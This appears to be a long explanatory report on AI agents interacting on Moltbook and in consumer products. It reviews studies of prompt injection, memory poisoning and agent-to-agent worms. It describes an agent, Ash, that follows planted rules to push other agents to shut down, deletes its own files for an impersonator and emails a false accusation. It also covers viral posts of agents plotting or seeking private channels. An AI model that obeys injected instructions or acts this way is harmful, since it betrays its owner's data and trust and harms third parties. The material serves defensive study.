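Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. According to Muse's internal instructions, which TIME reviewed, agents on many virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons". Each agent is supposed to remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. A lesson might be about what time of day reminders are most persuasive.

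A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company removes identifying details from what the agents learn and uses the results to improve the product as a whole. The lessons don't pass directly between users' machines. This is compatible with the instructions if Meta collects the lessons and changes how every Muse works. One owner's habits could still affect another owner's agent, but only through Meta.

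Removing names doesn't always make a lesson anonymous. The lesson "Users who plan a surprise party respond well to evening reminders" doesn't identify anyone, but one about the owner of three cafés who is opening a fourth in Chicago could identify her to people who know the business. The instructions leave the first round of editing to the agent, and a language model may not recognize which combination of details would identify someone.

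Owners can look for traces of these lessons in Muse's file browser, which includes session logs, but it's unclear whether the files show every lesson that leaves the machine. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its models, but it's also unclear whether opting out stops lessons from being sent. Owners who object to sharing them may want to ask Meta before relying on that setting.

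### What to settle before the agent talks to others

An owner should first decide what her agent may disclose. Some of the agents that answered the Tenable researcher's interview questions on Moltbook gave their owners' first names or hobbies, and one mentioned cameras in a chicken coop. Each detail is minor, but a stranger could collect them over several months. For the dinner, the agent needs to share only which evenings are free, not why the others aren't. It should never send a password or access key to another agent, even in a private message.

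Shopping and bargaining require more detail from the owner. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) explains that "buy me headphones" isn't enough for an agent to shop well, so the owner has to describe what she wants. The agent's messages to the seller then depend partly on that description.

An agent can reveal a limit without stating it. Suppose it is selling the owner's bicycle and may accept as little as $300. It asks for $400, then $350, $325 and $312.50. Each reduction is half the one before, so the remaining reductions will total $12.50. The buyer's agent can calculate the $300 limit from the offers alone.

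*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tests a defence that varies the offers at random. It uses differential privacy, which requires that similar limits produce nearly the same offers. For any set of possible offer sequences S and two such limits A and B,

P(S | A) ≤ e^ε × P(S | B) + δ

where P is the probability that the agent's offers fall in S, and smaller values of ε and δ mean better privacy. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made an opponent's guesses about the limit 43 to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still ended in a deal. An owner can't easily add this to a consumer agent. She can get some of the benefit by giving it a fixed price and deciding on any lower offer herself.

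The owner also has to decide what her agent may agree to. In August, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct had sent an email in her name without showing it to her first. The content was unremarkable, but she had expected to review it, and she disconnected her mailbox, according to Al Bayan. A message to another agent can commit the owner just as an email can. For a dinner with Tom, the owner might let the agent accept any free evening at a restaurant under $60 a person. Anything with a deposit or a cancellation fee should wait for her approval.

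Finally, she should check whether a reply can trigger an action. If Tom's agent writes "Thursday at 8, and please send me her address", her agent should treat the message as a request from Tom's side, not from her. In OpenClaw, Tom's agent would share the permissions of everyone else she has approved, so a separate agent that sees only her free evenings is safer. That agent can suggest a date, and she can add the dinner to her calendar herself.

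A limit on the number of replies is also useful. Two agents that answer each other automatically might settle a dinner date in three rounds and then keep thanking each other for hours. The harness sends the model the whole conversation each time. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 400 each round, 100 rounds use almost 3 million input tokens. At $5 per million, that would cost the owner about $15.

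## Judging what agents' posts on Moltbook show

Anyone can read what agents write on Moltbook, but readers can't tell from a post who decided what it would say. In the site's first week, people shared screenshots of agents that had apparently founded a religion, invented a secret language and plotted against humans. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, agents in the most widely shared posts seemed to notice that people were watching and to suggest private channels. Elon Musk saw the site as the beginning of the singularity. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was also impressed at first but soon called it "a dumpster fire".

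The religion was Crustafarianism, which worships lobsters. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports one owner's claim that his agent invented it while he slept, built a website for it and began to preach. Its tenets include "memory is sacred", "the heartbeat is prayer" and "context is consciousness". Memory, heartbeat and context are all OpenClaw terms, so the tenets' author was either an agent with its own files in the context window or a person who knew the software.

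### What would show that an agent acted unprompted

The owner's claim can be checked because OpenClaw saves transcripts. He could publish the agent's instruction files, his last messages before going to bed and the log of the run. If nothing in them mentions religion and a heartbeat started the run, the agent probably came up with the topic itself. A stronger test would be to run many copies of the agent with the same files and count how many invent a religion.

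Even then, the agent would have had instructions to draw on. Moltbook's instruction file included a suggestion to start a discussion about life as an agent. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md, the personality file, contains the words "You're becoming someone", as Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection*. It makes more sense to ask how much of a post came from the owner, how much from the site's instructions and how much from the model.

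A post that suggests a private channel is weak evidence of a plot unless other agents then set one up and use it for something harmful.

Researchers usually have only the public posts, with their authors, times and votes. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these data aren't enough to distinguish human prompting from an agent's own choices. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers about 93% of the posts from Moltbook's first two months, concludes the same.

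### Other explanations for the viral posts

A person may have written a post attributed to an agent and published it through the exposed database or with a simple script. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

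The agent may have written the post on its owner's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners use files such as SOUL.md to set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, some precisely and others loosely. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, all of whom had configured their agents themselves and given them guidance or source material. But owners who volunteer for an interview are probably more involved than most.

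The model may also have repeated patterns from its training data. Simon Willison dismissed the posts as "complete slop" in which agents replayed science fiction, TechRadar reports. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises the same possibility for the many early posts about consciousness. Lewis objects that models released before Moltbook opened can't have learned about it in training, so agents that described the site correctly must have used text in their context windows. This explains the posts' details about the site, but the idea of a machine wondering whether it is conscious is much older, and a model could easily have learned it from fiction.

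Finally, a few busy accounts can make an idea look popular. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the most active account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 18 an hour. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines groups of posts that seemed to show ideas spreading from agent to agent. In each case, one or a few agents had written most of the posts, and new posts quickly stopped appearing when those agents stopped posting.

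These explanations can all apply to the same post. An owner might ask for something provocative, the model might supply a science fiction plot, and a script might then publish it from fifty accounts.

### What timing reveals about the author

Ning Li tried to separate agents from people by how regularly they posted. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

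CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.30. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

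Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics and compared how common the topics were before and after the shutdown that followed the database leak.

| Topic | Timing of the first account | Share of posts before | Share of posts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% |
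| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | — | Down by 60% |
| Secret language | Unclear | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| "My human" | Unclear | 17.2% | 4.4% |

None of the topics started with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals. Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories, and attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instruction file, which contains it.

This is a good reason to doubt the stories, but it doesn't establish that people wrote them. An agent that follows its heartbeat can post irregularly, because it doesn't have to post at every visit. If it wakes every four hours and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time, its CoV is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95. Switching its laptop off for a few days could push the CoV above 1.0. A person who used a timer to post at regular intervals would look autonomous.

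The drop in the last two columns is also hard to interpret. "My human" fell more sharply than Crustafarianism, although Li doesn't think people were responsible for it. Interest in all these topics may just have faded after the first few days.

Li mainly checks the method by looking at who came back after the shutdown. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the authors who posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li says the regular agents returned first because they needed no new setup, even though Moltbook had replaced every agent's key. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times given are 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

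Lewis used timing to argue the other side. In a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days, an agent called Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type it. Minutes after another comment about feeling drained, Dominus described how it and its owner updated its memory files when it kept repeating a mistake. Lewis counts such posts as evidence that agents can describe their own setup and draw conclusions from it, but does not claim that they are conscious.

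The 0.43-second gap shows that a program sent the comments, but not who chose their subject. Dominus's owner could have asked it to discuss consciousness, or a script could have sent text that someone had prepared. So the two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Some accounts almost certainly ran by themselves for long periods, and people may still have started most of the stories that made the news.

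### What the main studies count as social behavior

Researchers have also asked whether agents influence each other, regardless of who set them up, but they define social behavior differently. Holtz looks for sustained conversation and replies in both directions. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, count behavior as social only if contact with other agents changes what an agent writes. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, examine whether agents respond to rewards, share norms and pick up each other's emotions.

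Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, ask whether Moltbook features such as votes and topic communities work as they do on human sites. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, compare overall patterns of activity and attention with those on Reddit and Twitter. The latest version of their paper, from October, covers by far the longest period.

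| Study | Period and sample | Signs of social behavior | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days; 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts | Short chains of contacts connect nearly all agents | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Li, Li and Zhou | First 12 days; about 290,000 posts | Topics settle around a stable average | Votes and comments don't change what agents write |
| Feng and colleagues | First month; 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts | Complaints about spam; conflict spreads within threads | Only 5.8% of posts clearly match the agent's stated interests |
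| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days; 120,811 authors, 1.3 million posts | Agents obey new technical limits at once | 91.4% of authors never return to their own threads |
| De Marzo and colleagues | First eight months; 184,909 agents, 4.2 million posts | Attention is as unequal and short-lived as on human sites | Long discussions get fewer upvotes than on Reddit |

Li, Li and Zhou ran the most direct test of influence. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten, and picked out the 30% with the most votes and the 30% with the fewest. They then measured whether the agent's next group moved toward the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

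net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. If an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.32, its net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. An agent that learns from votes should usually score above zero. The actual scores centered on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes.

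After agents commented on a post, their next 20 posts were also no more similar to it than their previous 20 had been, and the results resembled those for random posts from the same day. No agent stayed influential for long. When the researchers asked on Moltbook who the site's leading figures were, the agents gave no consistent answer and sometimes made up names.

### Rewards and norms

Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that success made the agent post more. Among the agents with the most karma, the site's measure of popularity, the share was around 60%.

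This measure can show an effect where there is none. Suppose an agent publishes one post a day for ten days, and the third gets the most upvotes. Seven of its ten posts come after that one, so its share is 70%, even though its pace never changed. Posts from the first viral days may have attracted unusual attention, which would put many agents' best posts early in their histories. Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the votes to rule out this kind of coincidence, but Feng and colleagues didn't do so for this measure. For less popular agents, the share fell to around 35%, which by the same logic would mean that upvotes discouraged them.

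The two groups also measured different things, since an agent could post more often after a success without changing its subject. Feng and colleagues examined content too, and found that for 71% of 9,214 agents, posts became less similar to the agent's own description after its most popular post. But they found that this similarity declines anyway as agents stay on the site, so the upvotes may not be the cause.

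Feng and colleagues' evidence for norms is more interesting. On February 9, agents published 356,389 posts for a token-trading system called mbc-20, 96% of all posts that day. In communities devoted to other topics, the researchers found 886 posts about this flood, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent complained that most of its feed was now code. The study doesn't show that the complaints made anyone stop, which is the only result Li, Li and Zhou would count as influence.

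Hostility within threads is similarly hard to interpret. When a post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments below it were hostile too, compared with 3.6% below other posts. Agents may have picked up the tone from the post, or the subject may have provoked each of them separately.

### Replies and conversations

Nearly every study finds few mutual exchanges, but the figures range from about 1% to 20%. Much of the difference depends on what counts as a reply. Suppose Tom's agent comments on a post by the owner's agent, which answers below the comment. Holtz would count this as a mutual exchange, and found that 19.7% of contacts were mutual. Price and colleagues count only comments made directly on posts, so they would record one contact from Tom's agent and nothing in return. They found that about 1% of contacts were mutual.

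The period also matters, because Holtz's data end before the largest waves of bulk comments in early February. An account that comments on thousands of posts and never gets an answer adds thousands of one-way contacts. But even Holtz's figure is below the 30 to 70% he cites for some human networks.

The two studies' figures for conversations also differ, but both can be right. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues found this in only 13.2%. De Marzo and colleagues examined only discussions with at least 25 comments, which have many more chances for someone to answer. Their crawler also reconstructed nearly complete threads, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues collected only some of the nested replies. Most threads may therefore be shallow, while long ones usually contain at least one short exchange. Even in the long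 discussions, the deepest chain typically had only three levels.

The human-like patterns that De Marzo and colleagues found don't require agents to influence each other. New comments on a post become rarer as the post ages, much as activity does on Twitter, but a feed that shows mostly new posts could cause this even if every agent ignored the others. Holtz makes the same point about the short chains that connect agents, which also appear in networks that aren't social. The votes differ more clearly from human behavior. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook.

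Zerhoudi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for much of this. They compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with what agents did. New posting limits and content filters changed behavior immediately. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist that agents follow at each visit. An agent that never returns to its own thread may have no step telling it to, and a change in the instructions can alter the behavior of thousands of agents on the same day without any of them persuading another.

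Whether researchers find that agents become more alike depends partly on how long they watch. Li, Li and Zhou found no steady narrowing of topics after the first three days. Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 agents that posted regularly, using nearly five months of data. Over the weeks, each agent's posts became less varied and slightly more like those of other agents. A twelve-day study could easily have missed such a slow change.

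Some agents stayed original, which Lai and colleagues link to their owners. In the interviews and a survey of 53 owners of distinctive agents, owners of original agents said they gave the agents unusual material from their own lives and changed it when the posts became repetitive. Owners of less original agents also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. The study can't show that the owners' efforts caused the difference, but it suggests that an agent's posts partly reflect how much work its owner puts in.

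### What Moltbook had become by October 2026

The kind of post that made Moltbook famous is now rare. Exame analyzed 24,538 posts from January 28 to October 1 and compared those from the viral phase with those from June to September.

| Share of sampled posts | Viral phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| By the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |
| About consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
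| About Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| About building agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| About security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

The most popular posts in September discussed issues such as whether approvals should expire and how tool calls can stay queued after losing their authorization. Moltbook listed more than 33,000 communities, but 80% of the recent posts were in the general one.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact percentages. Exame assigned topics by searching for keywords in each post's title and first 500 characters. Its figure for early posts about Crustafarianism is more than 30 times Ning Li's 0.51%, so the two probably searched for very different words.

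The 52% may also be too high. One of the busiest accounts, neo_konsi_s2bw, posts about every three minutes, or about 480 times a day. That would be about 5% of the roughly 10,000 daily posts that De Marzo and colleagues report, but the account wrote 10% of Exame's recent sample. Exame sampled posts from four fixed times a day, which may have favored accounts that post nonstop. Still, this could hardly explain a rise from 6% to 52%.

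The weekly number of active agents has also fallen by more than 90% since the busiest week, when De Marzo and colleagues counted about 124,000. Only a few dozen agents a day now post or comment for the first time. In eight months, 184,909 agents posted or commented at least once, about 6% of the 2.92 million that Moltbook listed in October. A similar share, 7.3%, were verified, but they are not necessarily the same agents.

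Meta's purchase of Moltbook in March doesn't seem to have caused a sudden change. Exame found the sharpest shift from June onward and didn't attribute it to Meta. Many owners may have lost interest, leaving a few automated accounts to fill the site.

Exame also found 651 comments that contained what looked like instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. The agents had apparently published these notes along with the comments. The notes show that a person or program had requested the comments, but they don't identify which one.

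### Estimating whether one person is behind a burst of posts

Suppose an agent tells its owner that forty agents on Moltbook recommend the same calendar app. If forty people's agents have tried the app, this is useful to know. If one person runs all forty accounts, it is probably an advertisement. The owner can weigh the evidence with Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if one person) / P(evidence if separate owners)

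The fraction is above 1 if the evidence fits one person better and below 1 if it fits separate owners better. The table compares two possible bursts, using invented probabilities. In both cases the owner starts with odds of 1 to 1.

| Evidence | If one person | If separate owners | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Burst A** | | | |
| Posts appear one after another, 12 seconds apart | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
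| Nearly all accounts are a day old | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| No account has a verified owner | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| **Burst B** | | | |
| Posts appear over half an hour, just after Moltbook adds "recommend a tool" to its checklist | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Accounts are between one and eight months old | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Accounts belong to forty X users with long, different histories | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

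For burst A, the odds that one person is responsible become 10 × 6 × 2 = 120 to 1, a probability of about 99%. For burst B, they fall to about 1 to 300, or 0.3%.

Account age would have been weaker evidence in Moltbook's first week, when almost every account was new. Its factor would have been close to 1, making burst A's odds 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. If new accounts are usually unverified regardless of who runs them, the last two facts about burst A partly overlap and the true odds are lower.

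It is difficult to tell from the timing of comments whether several accounts share an operator. Ning Li identified four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all those collected up to that point. When at least two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li considers this proof of a single operator. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a post typically appeared after 55 seconds, so unrelated programs that watch for new posts would often comment close together too.

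Nearly all the dated comments from the four accounts came on February 5, and all four then almost stopped commenting. That fits one operator well, although the whole site was unusually busy around that date. But each account's comments were more varied than usual, which Li says could mean several operators or one who used many different prompts. One operator still seems more likely, but the accounts' registration dates and verified owners would be better evidence than another measurement of the gaps.

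## How harmful instructions spread from agent to agent

An agent that reads forty recommendations for a calendar app may pass them on, and it may also pass on a harmful instruction. Prompt injection and memory poisoning work in much the same way whether the text comes from a stranger's email or another agent's post. But an email usually has one recipient, while hundreds of agents may read a post within an hour. Many of them read it on a timer, when no owner is watching. Some may then repeat the instruction in their own posts, which more agents read.

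### A simple model of spread

Call an agent a carrier once it has posted the harmful instruction. On average, each carrier creates this many new ones:

new carriers per carrier = readers × share that act on the post × share of those that repost it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 agents read a post, 5% of them act on it, and 10% of those repost it. Ten agents act and one reposts, so the post produces 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 new carrier, which is exactly the threshold. Below 1, each round is on average smaller than the last, and the spread dies out. At 0.5, one original post leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 carriers in total, including the first. At 2, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 carriers, within five hours if each round takes one 30-minute heartbeat.

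Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. The changes in the table are also invented.

| Safeguard | Factor it lowers | Change | New carriers per carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 1 |
| The platform removes the post early | Readers | 200 to 100 | 0.5 |
| Agents keep public posts out of memory and ask before risky actions | Share that act | 5% to 1% | 0.2 |
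| Owners approve what their agents post | Share that repost | 10% to 2% | 0.2 |

The model is crude. Growth slows when later carriers reach some agents that have already read the post, and it speeds up if an agent keeps the instruction in memory and posts it every day. A post can also do harm without spreading. In the example, ten agents act on the first post even if none of them repost it, and someone with fifty accounts can reach hundreds of agents without any other carriers.

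### How a background check affects the owner's conversation

OpenClaw's heartbeats share the owner's main conversation by default, so a post the agent reads during one can still be in the context window when the owner asks for something an hour later. If the heartbeat was uneventful, the owner doesn't know the agent read anything. If the agent later saves notes from the session, a claim from the post may enter long-term memory without its source.

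In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with posts that contained false claims but no hidden instructions. To keep real agents out of the experiment, they built an isolated copy of Moltbook called MissClaw. Their five OpenClaw agents all used the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in personality: bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical.

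Of the nine false claims, three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three praised the riskier of two fictional financial services, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. After an agent read one of the posts during a heartbeat, the researchers gave it a related task. They counted the agent as misled if it relied on the claim without pointing out the problem.

In the first experiment, the task followed immediately in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether all the comments agreed with it. Agreement had the larger effect, which is worrying because anyone can create several accounts that agree with each other. With both signals present, the bold agent was misled in 61% of runs and the skeptical one in 17%. The average for all five agents was about 47%, and it was still about 44% when they could search the web,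 because they didn't always search and sometimes trusted the post anyway.

The second experiment tested long-term memory. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks. The researchers either asked it to save its notes, using one of four wordings, or didn't ask. They then gave it the related task in a new session. The third experiment was similar, but the false post was one of 20 in a feed that kept growing. The table shows the results without web search.

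| Request to save notes | Claim saved (single post) | Misled later (single post) | Claim saved (one post in 20) | Misled later (one post in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

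Web search lowered the two highest rates of misled agents, from 76% to 42% and from 18% to 11%. With five agents and nine claims, each percentage seems to be based on 45 runs, so the dip from 18% to 13% in the fourth column is a difference of only two runs.

The zeros in the first row show that the agents didn't make these mistakes in a new session unless something had been saved. Agents saved false claims to long-term memory only when the owner made an ordinary request to save the day's notes.

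The last two columns are probably closer to everyday use, since agents rarely read just one post. The researchers tested Haiku 4.5, which is weaker than the models in most current personal agents, with OpenClaw's version of January 24, 2026. In February, a developer proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the session's transcript. OpenClaw has since added origin labels, but has also turned on nightly consolidation, which saves notes without any request. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current version.

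### Tests in which agents passed the instructions on

In the heartbeat study, the agents didn't have to repost anything. Two other groups tested the whole cycle on private networks.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested an attack on three open-source harnesses, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. They sent one message containing an instruction from an outside account. The first agent saved the instruction, and its next heartbeat led it to post the instruction in a shared chat, where another agent did the same. The chain reached three agents on each harness and also crossed from one harness to another, with no human involvement after the first message. Zha and Wang report a 100% success rate with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran, and both models are old and small.

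Another test removed agents' permissions on one harness. Without permission to send messages, an agent kept the instruction but didn't spread it. Blocking only file writes stopped the agent from keeping the instruction, but it still spread it to others. Removing both permissions prevented both, but the agent could then do little for its owner.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,250 trials of an OpenClaw version from March with five models. A trial counted as a success if the target agent changed its own startup instructions, carried out a test command after a restart and passed the instructions on. The success rate was 63% overall, from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Instructions that arrived through a skill succeeded most often, at 82%.

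*AgentWorm* estimates how many new carriers each carrier creates by multiplying the number of peers by the success rate, which combines the last two factors of the model above. With five peers, the result is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi, both well above the threshold. But the five peers are an assumption, and the success rates allow the infected agent up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. An agent that briefly sees a post among hundreds is much less likely to adopt the instructions in it. The paper's projection that about 95% of 40,000 agents would be infected even with Kimi depends on the same assumptions.

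Instructions also spread further when agents did not rewrite them. When each agent rewrote the instructions for the next one, the wording became vaguer and the chain reached an average of 3.0 agents, out of a maximum of five. The content stayed the same when agents shared a link to a web page or recommended a skill, and the chain reached an average of 4.1 agents with links and 4.8 with skills. However, taking down the page or skill stops further copies.

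An infected agent may show no visible signs. Kimi carried out the test command in 48% of trials but passed the instructions on in 55%, so an agent that has done no apparent damage may still be spreading them. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary protections turned on.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

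*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less controlled experiment. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server, and the other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a different server. The agents had email accounts and could run any command on their own virtual machines.

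In the clearest case of spread, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write rules for the server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful rules. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis followed the rules, so the case shows the link spreading between agents but not the harmful behavior.

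Another researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the existing channel because a Discord user ID stays the same when the name changes. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to get Ash to email a made-up accusation against someone to all its contacts. Several recipients asked about it within minutes.

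Sometimes the agents stopped an attack. One refused to publish a disguised injection meant for other agents, even after many variations of the request. Another agent, Doug, noticed that a researcher had asked both it and an agent named Mira for access to files. Doug warned Mira, and Mira decided to refuse such requests. But when someone claimed that their owner's accounts had been stolen, Doug and Mira checked by messaging the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. They then treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on that same account.

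*Agents of Chaos* is good evidence that agents can mislead each other, but weak evidence about what they do when left alone, because people started most of the agents' actions and the heartbeats often didn't work. The researchers also looked for examples of failure and didn't measure how often it occurs.

### Attacks and warnings on Moltbook

Several groups have searched Moltbook's posts for attacks on agents. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers the first 72 hours, and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studies language used to tell others to do something. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* compares two collections of different sizes.

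| Study | Sample | Flagged | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 2.6% | Embedded instructions for AI readers |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | 3.3% | Text patterns for seven types of attack |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 137,014 items | 10.1% | Seven types of injection |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | 18.4% | Words such as "run", "should" or "steps" |

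The percentages differ mainly because the studies use different definitions. Manik and Wang would count a post that says "you should back up your notes", so their 18.4% measures how often agents give advice, not how often they attack. Posts with such language received more replies containing warnings than other posts did. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent followed the advice.

Of the attacks that Zhang, Mei and colleagues found, 61.5% contained commands for a website's programming interface and 31.9% used social engineering. Conventional prompt injection made up only 3.7%. Of the replies to attack posts, 7.5% warned others or reported the post, 4.9% agreed with it, and 17% discussed it as philosophy. A reply that agrees with a post doesn't prove that the agent did anything beyond replying.

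The researchers also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts, but four posts account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The top one had 730,718 upvotes, although only 27,269 agents appear in the data. The sixfold difference is therefore weak evidence of what agents liked.

The evidence doesn't support a single main attacker, though a few accounts can dominate a small sample. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) makes the common claim that one actor wrote most of the prompt injection that researchers observed. The claim goes back to Riegler and Gautam, who found that one account wrote 17 of 28 comments with embedded commands (61%) and 18 of 21 manipulative comments (86%). Those small counts exclude the 506 posts with embedded instructions, whose busiest author, a different account, wrote 60 (about 12%). In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in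 the Wild*, one busy agent's share of the injections fell from 27% in the first collection to 3.1% in the larger one.

### More than a thousand visits from one campaign

The best evidence that real agents act on strangers' posts comes from a live test described in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The security company published posts linking to a harmless page and counted the visitors. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

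An address isn't necessarily one agent, and Zenity itself concludes that it reached hundreds of active agents. Many agents also open links routinely, so the result doesn't show that these agents would have sent someone their owner's mail. But they did act on text from a stranger, most of them probably during a heartbeat.

Obvious injections mostly failed in Zenity's preliminary tests, while ordinary-looking posts on topics that interested the agents did better. Visibility was a bigger obstacle, because spam pushed each new post out of the feed within about five to ten minutes. An agent that checked the newest posts every 30 minutes therefore had only a one-in-six to one-in-three chance of seeing a given post.

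Zenity also noticed other agents publishing variations of its posts, and it links to three examples. It doesn't report how many agents did this, whether their owners had asked them to, or whether the new posts brought further visitors. Without that information, no one can calculate how many new carriers each carrier produced on average. Nearly all of the campaign's reach may have come from Zenity's own accounts.

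### What no one has observed

None of these studies documents a harmful instruction that kept spreading among real owners' agents after its author stopped posting. Fortune warned in February that attacks could spread on a mass scale on a site like Moltbook, and Riegler and Gautam called its 1.5 million registered accounts a possible "dormant botnet". Most of those accounts never posted. Activity on Moltbook has since collapsed, so a new attack there would reach far fewer agents. The risk could grow again if the consumer agents, which have millions of users, start to read each other's messages.

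There is also no good evidence that agents on Moltbook conspire on their own initiative. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, such as similar names, identical posts or the same active hours. The largest group published the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names, which suggests one owner with many accounts. Zenity found no large-scale collaboration among autonomous agents, and Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* emphasizes that people instruct the agents on Moltbook.

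### Safeguards for contact with other agents

**Separate sessions.** OpenClaw's `isolatedSession` setting runs each heartbeat in a fresh session, which keeps a post the agent reads there from directly affecting the owner's conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of separation but didn't test it. It isn't enough on its own, because the heartbeat may still write to the memory files.

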